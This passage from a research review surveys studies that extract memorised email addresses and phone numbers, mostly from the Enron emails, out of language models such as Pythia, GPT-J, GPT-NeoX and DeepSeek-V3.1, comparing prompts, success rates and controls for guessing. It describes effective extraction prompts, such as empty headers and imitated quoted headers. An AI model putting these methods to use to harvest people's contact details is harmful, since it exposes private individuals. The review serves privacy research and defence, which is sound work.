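Duplicates may explain part of the difference. Cooper and colleagues drew unique emails, whereas Melis and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. If they left the duplicates in, a message stored in ten files was ten times as likely to enter their sample as a message stored in one, and models memorise repeated messages best. Consistent with this, Melis and colleagues found that 6.8 per cent of suffixes had a probability above 0.01, a larger share than Cooper and colleagues found with a threshold ten times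 lower.

In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the result also depended on the number of tries. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing was below the greedy rate of 1.3 per cent with 17 tries or fewer. When they required 99.9 per cent certainty, it took more than 169 tries to match the greedy rate. Someone using ordinary random settings will therefore recover less than the greedy rate suggests after a few tries, but more after thousands.

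The choice of measure can change which model looks riskier. Hayes and colleagues compared Pythia with 1 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, both trained on the Pile. Pythia had the higher greedy rate on Enron emails, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of tries.

With unlimited tries, the rate levelled off at 9.04 per cent for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 16.07 per cent for the one with 12 billion. These ceilings count every suffix that has any chance of appearing, so they don't measure the share of emails that someone could actually obtain.

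Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose a definition that avoids this problem. They count text as extractably memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than would be expected for comparable text it has not seen, and is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries. In their example of 100,000 tries, text needs a probability of about 0.00003 per try to be 95 per cent certain to appear. The Enron tests use a threshold of 0.001, which is well above that, so text that reaches it meets the second condition.

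Under their definition, an extraction test can also miss much of the text a model has memorised. When they tested a 70-billion-parameter model on one novel, they found evidence that it had memorised 68.5 per cent of the book, but only 12.3 per cent would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. They did not run this comparison on email. The Enron rates are best read as the share of tested passages that come out under the test conditions, with an unknown further amount stored in the model.

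### Is email easier to extract than other text?

Cooper and colleagues ran the same near-verbatim test on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The extraction rate was 1.88 per cent, about a quarter of the 7.80 per cent for Pythia on the Enron emails. The two tests used different models and different text, so the comparison cannot show that newer models memorise less or that email is easier to extract than Wikipedia text.

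Hayes and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested the same Pythia models on several parts of the Pile. The extraction rate for the Enron emails was higher than for Wikipedia and lower than for GitHub code. Some of the gap between Enron and Wikipedia therefore comes from the text. The number of training passes cannot explain it, since the models made more passes over Wikipedia than over the emails. Cooper and colleagues point to duplication within the Enron corpus, which is a plausible explanation, but neither group tested models trained without the duplicate emails.

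### What the rates leave out

The Enron tests cover only a small part of each message. Cooper and colleagues excluded emails shorter than 100 tokens, which rules out many quick replies, and tested only tokens 51 to 100 of the rest. Records in the sample used for *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* averaged 346 tokens, so the tested part is about a seventh of an average email. The same paper says a typical Enron email ends with a footer giving the sender's name and contact details. In a long message that footer falls outside the tested tokens, even though signatures are among the most repeated text in the corpus. The rate for whole mailboxes could be higher or lower than 7.80 per cent.

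Some of the extracted emails are probably newsletters, automatic reports or legal notices. Sampling only unique emails removes identical messages but not successive issues of a daily newsletter. Mass mailings repeat so much of their text that they are likely to make up a larger share of the extracted emails than of the corpus.

In the Wikipedia controls for OLMo 2, Cooper and colleagues found five passages in supposedly new articles that at least one of the models could reproduce, and traced all five to older text. One came from a standard description of Philippine provincial boards that appears on about 80 pages. The models had memorised the wording, but it revealed nothing specific about the new article. Similarly, a model that completes a company's standard confidentiality notice has reproduced email text without exposing anyone.

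None of these studies counts how much of the extracted text is personal. Hayes and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend measuring extraction separately for sensitive text. The closest available figure is a base rate from *Analyzing Leakage*, in which an automatic tool found a person's name in 81.45 per cent of sampled Enron records. Multiplying this figure by the extraction rate would be misleading, because the names may lie outside the 50 tested tokens and the extracted emails are not a random selection.

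*A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) describes categories for Enron emails that include "Purely Personal" and "Personal but in a Business Context". Researchers could run the extraction tests separately on each category to see whether models reproduce private messages as often as routine ones. This would also capture sensitive messages that contain no name or number, such as one that mentions an illness, which a search for contact details would miss.

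The tests also require the tester to have the first 50 tokens of the message. This makes them a good way to find out what a model has stored, but a poor imitation of a stranger looking for information, because someone who can type the opening of a private email word for word usually has the rest of it too. More realistic cases are a person who has only a fragment of an email, or a user who happens to type a common opening and gets someone else's message.

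Extraction is possible with much less information in the prompt, however. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-J 5,000 times with only an empty email header, and its replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

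## Which email addresses and phone numbers come out?

Someone who wants email addresses and phone numbers, no matter whose, can extract them from a model without having any of its training text. To measure how many of these details are real, Makhlouf and colleagues sent 315,000 prompts to seven models trained on the Pile and compared the replies with the Enron emails. The replies contained 1,843 email addresses and 1,091 phone numbers from those emails, which are 2.1 per cent of the addresses and 4.0 per cent of the numbers that the models could have memorised.

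### Three kinds of prompt

The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-Neo, and GPT-J. They used three kinds of prompt, which require different amounts of knowledge. An empty header has blank "From", "To" and "Subject" lines, so writing one requires knowing only that the training data included email. A lead-in phrase, such as "please send an email to", would normally be followed by a contact detail. A real opening is the first words of an email from the training data.

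In each run, one model received 5,000 prompts of one kind. Makhlouf and colleagues did three runs for every combination of model and kind of prompt, 63 runs in all. They collected every distinct string in the replies that had the form of an email address or phone number, and kept those that occur in the Enron part of the Pile. The table gives the average number kept per run.

| Model | Addresses: empty header | Addresses: lead-in phrase | Addresses: real opening | Numbers: empty header | Numbers: lead-in phrase | Numbers: real opening |
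|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 7 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 88 | 3 | 75 | 45 | 7 | 35 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 172 | 27 | 163 | 58 | 15 | 58 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 263 | 18 | 184 | 90 | 22 | 74 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 374 | 114 | 413 | 76 | 59 | 180 |

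The Pythia models give the clearest evidence on size because they differ only in size. With an empty header, the model with 1.4 billion parameters produced 263 real addresses per run and the one with 160 million produced 6. The larger model is nine times the size and produced about 40 times as many addresses, although this ratio is rough because the smaller model's count varied a lot between runs. GPT-J produced the most addresses with every kind of prompt, but it comes from a different family, so its 374 addresses do not show how a Pythia model of that size would behave.

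Prompting with real training text made little difference to the number of email addresses produced. GPT-J produced 413 per run from real openings and 374 from empty headers, a gap within the variation between runs. The two largest Pythia models in the table produced more addresses from the empty header. Real openings did help with phone numbers, at least for GPT-J, which produced more than twice as many from them.

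Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that the empty header works because it resembles the start of the emails in the training data. But the Pile doesn't include the messages' own headers, so the resemblance is probably to the headers quoted in replies and forwards, where an address often comes straight after "To". The lead-in phrases may have done worst because many other things can follow "please send an email to", such as a name or a department.

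The 413 addresses may also include some that the model copied from its prompt. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) examines this problem in ten-turn conversations with GPT-J and two larger Pythia models. Most of the conversations began with the first twelve words of a real Enron message, which contained 3.9 real addresses on average. In the main experiment, 53 per cent of the real details in GPT-J's replies were already in the text it had been given, compared with 36 per cent for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and 29 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter one. If only a tenth of the 413 addresses were copies, the real openings would have done no better than the empty header, which contains no addresses to copy.

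After excluding copies, Khaderi and colleagues still found an average of 0.5 to 1.9 real details per conversation when the models had no documents to consult. Naming the company drew out more details. When the largest model received each prompt without the earlier conversation, about 1.3 of its 1.9 details came in the last three turns, two of which mentioned Enron.

### Real details and plausible inventions

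A model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. In Makhlouf and colleagues' runs with lead-in phrases, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo wrote an average of 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, of which only 27 matched the training data. It also wrote 939 strings formatted as phone numbers, of which 15 matched.

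Makhlouf and colleagues chose this setup to repeat an earlier measurement. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether giving a model documents to consult changes how much of its training data it leaks. They reported 245 email addresses from the same model without documents, using the same number of prompts, but did not check the addresses against the training data. We cannot conclude that only 27 of those 245 were real, because Makhlouf and colleagues used different generation settings and divided their prompts between email addresses and phone numbers. Still, their result shows that a count of address-like strings can be many times the number of real addresses.

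Counting address-like strings without checking them can also rank models in the wrong order. With an empty header, Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters wrote more of these strings per run than GPT-J (6,382 compared with 4,963), but a smaller share of them were real (4.1 per cent compared with 7.5 per cent). Even with GPT-J, someone without the training data would have about twelve unconfirmed addresses for every confirmed one, and no obvious way to tell them apart.

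This experiment checks the model's output only against the Enron emails, so an address that the model memorised from a web page elsewhere in the Pile counts as invented. The number of real addresses is probably higher than the experiment found.

Other matches may be lucky guesses, which the next section covers. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, point out that Enron's own addresses usually join a first name and a surname in a fixed pattern, so a model can produce a real address by combining a common first name with a common surname.

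A model can guess phone numbers correctly too, because an office's numbers often share their first six digits. If a company uses 3,000 of the 10,000 numbers that begin with the same six digits, a model that has learned those digits and adds four at random will produce one of the company's numbers 30% of the time. All seven models were trained on the Enron emails, so the experiment has no negative control to show how many matches come from guessing.

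The choice of reference list matters for the same reason. Khaderi and colleagues compared replies with 168,202 addresses from the public Enron corpus, including those in message headers. Makhlouf and colleagues used 86,689 addresses that also occur in the Pile's version. The two groups may have extracted addresses differently, but some of the extra addresses in the longer list probably occur only in the headers that the Pile's builders removed. A model that outputs one of these either guessed it or learned it from another source.

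### Repeated details are the ones that come out

Makhlouf and colleagues grouped the email addresses and phone numbers by how often they occur in the Enron emails, then counted how many in each group appeared in at least one of the 63 runs.

| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses recovered | Share of group | Phone numbers recovered | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2% | 8 | 1.4% |
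| 2–3 | 76 | 0.3% | 135 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 49 | 0.3% | 64 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 189 | 0.7% | 245 | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 | 2.5% | 264 | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 | 26.9% | 375 | 26.3% |

An address that occurred once had about a 1 in 600 chance of being recovered, while one that occurred 50 times or more had a better than 1 in 4 chance. The recovery rate was nearly flat up to five occurrences, rose a little up to 13, and then climbed steeply. Addresses with 14 or more occurrences made up a fifth of all addresses but 83 per cent of those recovered. The most repeated fifth of phone numbers accounted for 59 per cent of the phone numbers recovered.

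Lucky guesses would produce the flat part of the table, since a guess is as likely to hit a number that occurs once as one that occurs five times. If memorisation explained these recoveries, the rate should rise with each additional copy. Guessing would also explain why rare phone numbers came out several times as often as rare addresses, because there are far fewer plausible phone numbers than addresses. About a fifth of the recovered phone numbers, 207 of 1,091, occur five times or fewer. For addresses the figure is 128 of 1,843, so guessing would change the total much less.

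Guessing could also distort the top of the table. Enron employees' addresses are easy to guess and probably occur more often than outsiders', which would raise the recovery rate for repeated addresses even without memorisation. However, phone numbers cannot be guessed from people's names, and their recovery rate rises to almost the same level. Wei and colleagues' randomised experiment also suggests that repetition itself causes most of the increase.

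An earlier version of Makhlouf and colleagues' paper used a different test, which also found strong memorisation of a minority of details. It compared the probability a model gave to each real detail with the probabilities it gave to about 100 alternatives. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters ranked the real detail first 14 per cent of the time and GPT-J 21 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. The median real detail, however, ranked no higher than chance would predict in either model. The researchers nevertheless interpreted GPT-J's higher median as evidence that it had memorised most of the details more strongly.

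Makhlouf and colleagues then took the ten details that GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters had memorised most strongly, and searched for the most probable continuation of three prompts for each. The search found the exact detail in 6 of 30 attempts. One of the six was an address for the administration of Enron's mail system, not a person's. Shared mailboxes and automatic senders, like people who write a lot of email, typically have addresses that are repeated frequently, so the 1,843 recovered addresses presumably include some shared or automatic ones. The researchers do not report how many belong to individuals.

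### Contact details from the rest of the Pile

Subramani and colleagues measured the 13.6 per cent given in the first section on details from the whole Pile. They found the details with improved text patterns, then gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and had the models continue with the most likely tokens.

| Type of detail | Repeated exactly by Pythia, 6.9 billion | Number repeated |
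|---|---|---|
| Email address | 19.6% | 42 of 214 |
| IP address (identifies a device on a network) | 14.2% | 18 of 127 |
| US or Canadian phone number | 3.3% | 2 of 61 |
| The same with the country code | 4.9% | 4 of 81 |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of details in the sample. Phone numbers make up almost a third of it, but Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses and only about 300,000 North American phone numbers. A sample with the same mix as the Pile would have given a higher average. (Their phone estimate also suggests that most of the tens of millions of detections in the 2023 audit were false alarms.)

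The share of email addresses repeated exactly rose with model size, as is usual, from 2.3 per cent at 160 million parameters to 12.6 per cent at 1 billion and 19.6 per cent at 2.8 billion, but it did not rise further at 6.9 billion. Phone numbers showed no clear trend, which is unsurprising because the largest model repeated only six.

The largest model gave the correct area code for 20 per cent of the phone numbers without a country code, but the whole number for only 3 per cent. Subramani and colleagues treat a correct area code as an additional privacy risk, since it indicates where someone lives. But it is weak evidence of memorisation, because the model may have inferred it from a city mentioned in the preceding text.

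Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number, and generated 32 continuations of the text just before each detail. He then repeated the test with an unrelated opening to exclude strings that a model writes in many contexts, such as a widely published helpdesk address. A document counted as leaked only if the model wrote the exact detail after the original text and not after the unrelated opening.

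Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters leaked 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6 per cent. The rate was 21.3 per cent for email addresses and 9.5 per cent for phone numbers. Before the control, the rate for email addresses was 26.7 per cent, so the control removed about a fifth of the successes. Much of the leakage came from computer code and similar text, where 35.8 per cent of documents leaked, compared with 12.1 per cent for ordinary prose. Email is more like ordinary prose, but Maricato gives no separate figure for Enron.

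This control makes his results hard to compare with Makhlouf and colleagues'. A model that writes an address after an empty header needs no particular opening to produce it, so Maricato's test might discard that address as generic. But if the address belongs to an employee whose signature occurs hundreds of times, the employee is still exposed. Maricato's test is suited to finding out whether a model has memorised a particular document, while prompting with an empty header shows what someone can collect without having any document.

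The unrelated opening does not rule out guesses based on a name either, because when Maricato replaced the original text, he also removed any name from which the model could have built the address. He argues that a model cannot reproduce by chance a detail from a document it never trained on, but he tested only contact details from documents in the training data.

### Prompts in other languages

The tests so far used prompts in the language of the training text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether a translated prompt can also extract a memorised detail. They collected English passages from the Pile's main web collection, each leading up to an email address, phone number or Twitter username, and had another model translate them into four languages. They searched the web for a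 sample of 200 translations for each type of detail and found no copies, so the tested models had probably not trained on the translations.

Of the seven models they tested, GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-Neo are known to have trained on the Pile. GPT-J leaked the most of these three:

| Type of detail | Passages tested | English | French | Italian | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 4,695 | 726 | 121 | 114 | 108 | 109 |
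| Phone number | 3,000 | 495 | 18 | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| Twitter username | 9,005 | 1,020 | 426 | 450 | 444 | 337 |

Translation cut the number of leaked email addresses to about a sixth, usernames to about 40 per cent, and phone numbers to almost none. Nazare and colleagues write that usernames leak at far higher rates than the other types, but their sample contained many more usernames. As a share of the passages tested for each type, GPT-J leaked 11 per cent of usernames, 15 per cent of email addresses and 17 per cent of phone numbers in English.

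Models may have guessed or copied some of the answers to translated prompts. A person's name normally stays the same in translation, as does any address or username already in the passage, so a model can build or copy the answer without having memorised the English text. This would also fit the large difference between the results for usernames, which often resemble a name, and phone numbers, which do not.

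The other four models, from the Llama and Qwen families, kept a much larger share of their English successes after translation, between 42 and 69 per cent for email addresses. Nazare and colleagues attribute this to the models' multilingual training. But the models' developers have not confirmed that the training data included these passages, so guessing is harder to rule out.

The researchers also reworded the passages, which is closer to the situation of someone who knows roughly what a text was about but has no copy. Rewording the English passages cut the number of leaked email addresses and usernames to between a quarter and a third of the original number. Rewording and translating them cut it to about a tenth. Nobody has run the same test on the Enron emails, where quoted headers and repeated signatures may make the exact wording of a prompt less important.

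## Can someone obtain a named person's details, or does the model only guess?

Prompting a model with an empty email header produces real addresses, but the person prompting it cannot choose whose. Someone looking for a particular person usually starts with a name. When researchers put about 3,300 names into a plain sentence such as "the email address of Mira Oakes is", no model trained on the Pile gave more than five correct addresses. Better prompts raised the rate to a few per cent. Some of those answers were probably guesses, since many addresses join a first name and a surname.

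### Completing a text and answering a question

Huang, Shao and Chang distinguish memorisation from association in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* In their terms, a model has memorised a detail if some passage from its training data prompts it to produce that detail. It can associate the detail with its owner if it also produces it from a prompt written without access to the training data, usually one containing the owner's name. This sense of "memorised" is narrower than usual because it requires successful extraction. Association matters more when a stranger is looking for someone's email address, because the stranger normally doesn't have the text that precedes the address in the training data.

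To compare the two, Huang and colleagues collected email addresses from the bodies of Enron messages and matched them to names using a database from the University of California, Berkeley. They left out Enron's own addresses because these follow a pattern a model can guess. They also dropped addresses whose domain (the part after the @) appeared fewer than three times. That left 3,238 name-address pairs. Three sizes of GPT-Neo each generated 100 tokens after every prompt, always choosing the most likely token. The researchers took the first address in each output as the answer.

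| What the prompt contained | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 tokens before the address | 0.90% | 3.03% | 5.47% |
| The 100 tokens before it | 0.86% | 4.57% | 7.60% |
| The 200 tokens before it | 1.11% | 5.53% | 8.80% |
| The name in a plain sentence | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| The name in a form ("name: …, email:") | 0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| The name followed by "mailto:" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
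| The name in an imitated quoted header | 0.22% | 0.49% | 1.24% |
| The name after five other people's names and addresses | 0.09% | 0.37% | 0.59% |

The largest model completed 285 addresses from 200 tokens of preceding text, but only one from a plain sentence containing a name. Among the prompts that used a name alone, the quoted header worked best, with 40 correct answers. It imitates the top of a quoted message, with "Original Message" followed by "From:" and the sender's name. Huang and colleagues admit that this prompt breaks their own definition of association, because they got the idea from the training data. This matters little in practice, because anyone who has received a forwarded email could write the same lines.

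### When the employer is known

Accuracy rose sharply when the prompt also contained the person's email domain, which someone who knew where the person worked might supply. Huang and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that joins the first initial to the surname, unless it is given examples of other addresses at the same domain, in which case it copies their most common pattern.

In 2023, other researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, using a nearly identical list of people. The table shows the results for the plain sentence.

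| Examples from the same domain | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | GPT-4 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.77% | 18.80% | 15.75% |
| One | 30.54% | 31.88% | 42.90% |
| Five | 37.06% | 48.19% | 46.85% |

GPT-4 gave nearly half of the addresses correctly after five examples, but the rule did almost as well without any training data. Of GPT-Neo's 1,200 correct answers with five examples, all but 17 fit one of 28 common patterns. High rates in this setting mainly show that a model can copy a company's naming pattern.

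When the examples came from other domains, neither OpenAI model exceeded 0.52 per cent with any prompt. With the preceding text from the emails, GPT-3.5 reached 5.23 per cent and GPT-4 3.97 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of memorisation, because OpenAI had not disclosed the models' training data and the researchers reported no test on addresses that could not have been in it.

### Larger models and phone numbers

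Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, extended the test to GPT-J and to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. Their data covered 3,294 people with email addresses and 3,101 with phone numbers. An earlier version of ChatGPT had matched the phone numbers to their owners, so some pairs may be wrong.

| Model | Address: plain sentence | Address: quoted header | Phone number: best of four prompts |
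|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 0% | 0.21% | 0.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 0% | 0.49% | 0.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.03% | 1.21% | 0.10% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.15% | 2.06% | 0.48% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 0.03% | 3.31% | 0.81% |

The quoted header worked better with each increase in model size, while the plain sentence remained almost useless. For phone numbers, the best result was 25 correct answers, from GPT-NeoX when prompted with "call", the person's name and "at".

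The two papers, which share three authors, interpret the quoted header differently. In 2022 Huang and colleagues attributed the header's success to memorised sequences, because it differs from the failed "mailto:" prompt only in its longer opening. Shao and colleagues then checked how many of GPT-NeoX's 109 correct answers completed a line that appeared verbatim in the training data. Only 40 did, and Shao and colleagues counted the other 69 as association. But some of the 69 may be guesses, which this check cannot detect.

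Shao and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when a name and a detail appeared together more often, or closer together, in the training data. They combined both factors in a score and ran the same analysis on general facts, such as which country a town is in. At similar scores, GPT-J answered over 30 per cent of the general questions correctly but under 5 per cent of those about Enron correspondents. They suggest that addresses are harder to produce because they are several tokens long, while most of the general answers were one token, and because emails are less orderly than encyclopaedia articles.

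### Many attempts at the same person

Someone with a copy of the model can ask about the same person hundreds of times. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. They first corrected a weakness in the earlier list of people. The 3,333 people on that list shared only 404 email domains, and 30 domains accounted for 45 per cent of the people, so a prompt that included other people's addresses as examples could give away the target's domain. They kept one person per domain, set aside 64 whose details the attacker was assumed to know, and tested GPT-J on the remaining 308.

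| What the prompt contained | Tries per person | Correct address at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Name in a quoted header | 1 | 3.9% |
| Name, in four wordings | 256 | 14.0% |
| Name and other people's addresses | 440 | 23.4% |
| The text before the address | 1 | 21.5% |
| The text before the address | 256 | 39.0% |

These rates show how often the correct address was somewhere among the answers. Nakka and colleagues point out that a stranger would still have to pick it out of up to several hundred candidates. They suggest ranking the candidates by the probability the model assigns to each, but the experiment did not test whether that works.

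The same team tested GPT-J on the phone numbers of 1,952 people in *PII-Compass* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024). Each of six prompts containing only the person's name found about 0.15 per cent of the numbers or fewer. Placing part of a real email about someone else before the question raised the best rate to 0.92 per cent, or about 18 people. With roughly 2,300 prompts per person, the correct number appeared at least once for 6.86 per cent of people.

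Lucky guesses could explain part of that last figure. If a model gets the first six digits right and keeps changing the last four, 2,300 different answers would cover 23 per cent of the 10,000 possibilities. Models repeat themselves and often get the first digits wrong, so luck would produce a lower rate. But the experiment included no made-up people or numbers for comparison, so we can't tell how much lower.

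### The argument that most reported leakage is reconstruction

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that earlier research mistook pattern completion for memorisation. In their view, a correct answer is evidence of memorisation only if the prompt did not already contain most of it. They measure this with an overlap score:

overlap = length of the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the detail ÷ length of the detail

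Before comparing, they put everything in lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they drop the ending, such as ".com", score the part before the @ (the local part) and the domain separately, and average the two scores, weighted by length. For a phone number, they compare only the digits.

Suppose Mira Oakes has the address mira.oakes@example.com, and the prompt is "The email of Mira Oakes is". The local part has nine letters, and all nine appear together in the prompt, so it scores 1. The domain, "example", has seven letters, and the longest run it shares with the prompt is one letter, so it scores 1/7. The overall score is (9 × 1 + 7 × 1/7) ÷ 16, or 0.63.

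| Prompt | Detail | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "The email of Mira Oakes is" | mira.oakes@example.com | 0.63 |
| The same, after a colleague's address at example.com | mira.oakes@example.com | 1 |
| "The email of Mira Oakes is" | mo47@example.com | 0.18 |
| "The phone of Mira Oakes is" | 555-0142 | 0 |

The main experiments covered 32 languages and used three multilingual models trained on mC4, a large collection of web pages. Given the 100 tokens before an address, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 527 addresses, or 1.08 per cent. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed. The success rate was close to zero for addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Most of the phone numbers that the models completed were almost identical to another number in the prompt, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

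When the prompts contained a name, about 80 per cent of the correct addresses were at Gmail, and in nearly all of those the part before the @ matched the name. The few correct phone numbers came from prompts that also included the person's email address, which already contained the digits.

Luo and colleagues then repeated the tests on 16,826 cases from outside the training data. At any given level of overlap, the models succeeded about as often on these as on details from the training data. This is strong evidence that the models were mostly guessing in the main experiments. Guessing also complicates research on how further training affects leakage. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered far fewer details when the answers were random and had no regular link to the name.

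### The rerun on Enron emails

Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails. Given the text before each address, the model correctly completed 333 addresses, or 0.95 per cent. The average overlap was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for those it got wrong. When asked for a named person's address, using four different prompts, it gave 28 correct answers, or 0.21 per cent of all attempts. Half of these were addresses at general email providers such as Hotmail.

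This rerun is much weaker evidence than the multilingual experiments. For GPT-J, Luo and colleagues report neither the success rate at low overlap nor a test on addresses outside the training data. An average overlap of 0.77 could come from 333 fairly guessable addresses, or from a large guessable group and a smaller group that the model had clearly memorised. The misses also count against a simple explanation by cues, because the text before them contained more than half of the address on average, yet the model failed in about 99 per cent of all cases.

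The overlap score cannot separate a guess from a memory either. It would be 0.63 whether GPT-J had memorised Mira's address from her signature or worked it out from her name. Throwing out every answer with a high overlap therefore gives only a minimum for memorisation.

Of the 28 addresses the model gave correctly when asked by name, 14 were not at a general email provider. For these, the average overlap with the prompt was 0.92 for the local part but only 0.71 for the whole address, so the model had to produce a domain that its prompt mostly did not contain. It may have learned from the emails where the person worked and then guessed the rest, in which case the answer would be only partly a guess.

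None of the 28 answers came from the fourth prompt. This conflicts with earlier work if the fourth prompt was the quoted header, as it was in the papers whose tests Luo and colleagues repeated. Shao and colleagues got 68 correct addresses from GPT-J with the quoted header, and Nakka and colleagues also found it the best of the four prompts on the same model. Small differences in formatting may explain the conflict. In *PII-Scope*, adding five tokens of typical email punctuation before the quoted header raised the success rate from 3.9 to 6.8 per cent.

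Differences in the training data also limit how far the multilingual results apply to Enron. The addresses that Huang and colleagues tested each appeared 26 times on average in the training text. Luo and colleagues do not report how often each detail appeared in mC4, but their models rarely produced real addresses when given no name. The largest model wrote 640,000 passages in response to requests for email addresses, and those passages contained 140 real addresses. In one test by Makhlouf and colleagues, a model trained on the Pile produced an average of 27 real Enron addresses from 5,000 prompts, about 25 times as many per prompt. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and reference lists, but it suggests that Enron addresses may be easier to extract than most.

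### What guessing cannot explain

The clearest evidence of memorisation in the Pile models comes from the tests on email openings, which do not depend on names. In these tests, the largest Pythia model completed hundreds of Enron passages but none from the control emails.

Huang and colleagues ran a control to test whether the model was only guessing email addresses. They took the same number of addresses from the Enron database that did not appear in the training text, and used the quoted header again. The largest GPT-Neo model got 0.19 per cent of these right (about 6 answers), compared with 1.24 per cent (about 40) for addresses it had trained on. If the two groups are equally easy to guess, about 34 of the 40 correct answers depended on the training data. But the addresses outside the training text may be harder to guess, because people whose addresses never appear in the body of an email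 may also work at less familiar companies.

The number of times each address occurred in the training text supports the same conclusion. Half the addresses on the list occurred six times or fewer. Among those the model gave in response to the quoted header, the median was 20.5 occurrences. When the prompt included the domain, the median for correct answers was 7 to 9, close to that of the whole list. Repetition therefore made little difference in the tests where a naming rule was enough, but it mattered where the model had to supply the domain itself, as we would expect if it was relying on memory.

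Phone numbers are a better test, because a model can't work one out from a person's name. Suppose a model knew the first six digits of every person's number and guessed the last four. It would be right about once in 10,000 attempts, so it would probably get none of 3,101 questions right. Even if it guessed only among the 3,000 numbers that a company used, it would typically get one right. GPT-NeoX got 25 right. Some people may share a switchboard number, which would make guessing easier, and Shao and colleagues did not check for this. However, many people would have to share numbers to explain the whole difference.

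Asking for a named person's number is also a stricter test than counting all the real phone numbers in a model's output. In one experiment by Khaderi and colleagues, 25 to 47 per cent, depending on the model, of the new phone-like strings that models wrote were real numbers from the corpus. Some of these could be lucky guesses within a company's range of numbers, whereas a guess at Mira's number succeeds only if it matches hers.

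The objection is stronger for phone numbers that a model completes from preceding text. A signature often gives an office number and a fax number on consecutive lines, and the two may differ only in the last digits. Tests of phone number completion therefore need to exclude prompts that contain a similar number.

### Newer models asked by name

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested three much newer models. They mainly studied the effect of further training, which the next section covers, but they first measured what the released models disclosed. They collected Enron employees' addresses from message headers and removed any that followed one of six common patterns, such as firstname.surname. They then drew 200 people from the rest. They also invented 100 employees and gave them irregular addresses that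 are not in the corpus.

The researchers asked the model for each address in five different wordings, sampled ten answers each time, and counted an address as recovered if any of the ten was exactly right.

| Model | Real addresses recovered | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% (1 of 200) | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% (10 of 200) | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% (31 of 200) | 9% |

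The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion. The models also differ in ways other than size. The smallest model usually declined to answer, so its low rate is a poor measure of what it has memorised.

None of the models' answers matched the invented employees' addresses. But this control is easier to pass than it looks, because the invented addresses combined a few letters of the name with an arbitrary two-digit number, which no sensible guess would match. Real addresses that the filter missed may be easier to guess. For example, someone called Robert might have an address beginning with "bob", which matches none of the six patterns. A stricter control would use real but irregular addresses that were not in the models' training data, though these would be hard to find because the corpus has been copied so widely.

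The researchers also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew, without naming anyone. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 50 real addresses, and 82 per cent of those it listed were genuine. Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that this answers Luo and colleagues, since the prompt contained no name to copy. But a model could recall the names of well-known Enron executives from news coverage and add "@enron.com" in the usual pattern. The 31 irregular addresses are better evidence of memorisation. They also suggest that someone asking a large recent model about a former Enron employee is more likely to succeed than the tests on the Pile models imply, at least with several tries.

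### What the answers are worth to a stranger

Given the quoted header, GPT-NeoX produced an email address for 3,234 of the 3,294 people, and 109 of those addresses (about one in 30) were correct. Given its best phone prompt, it produced a phone number for 2,124 people, and 25 of those numbers (about one in 85) were correct. A wrong address or number may belong to somebody else.

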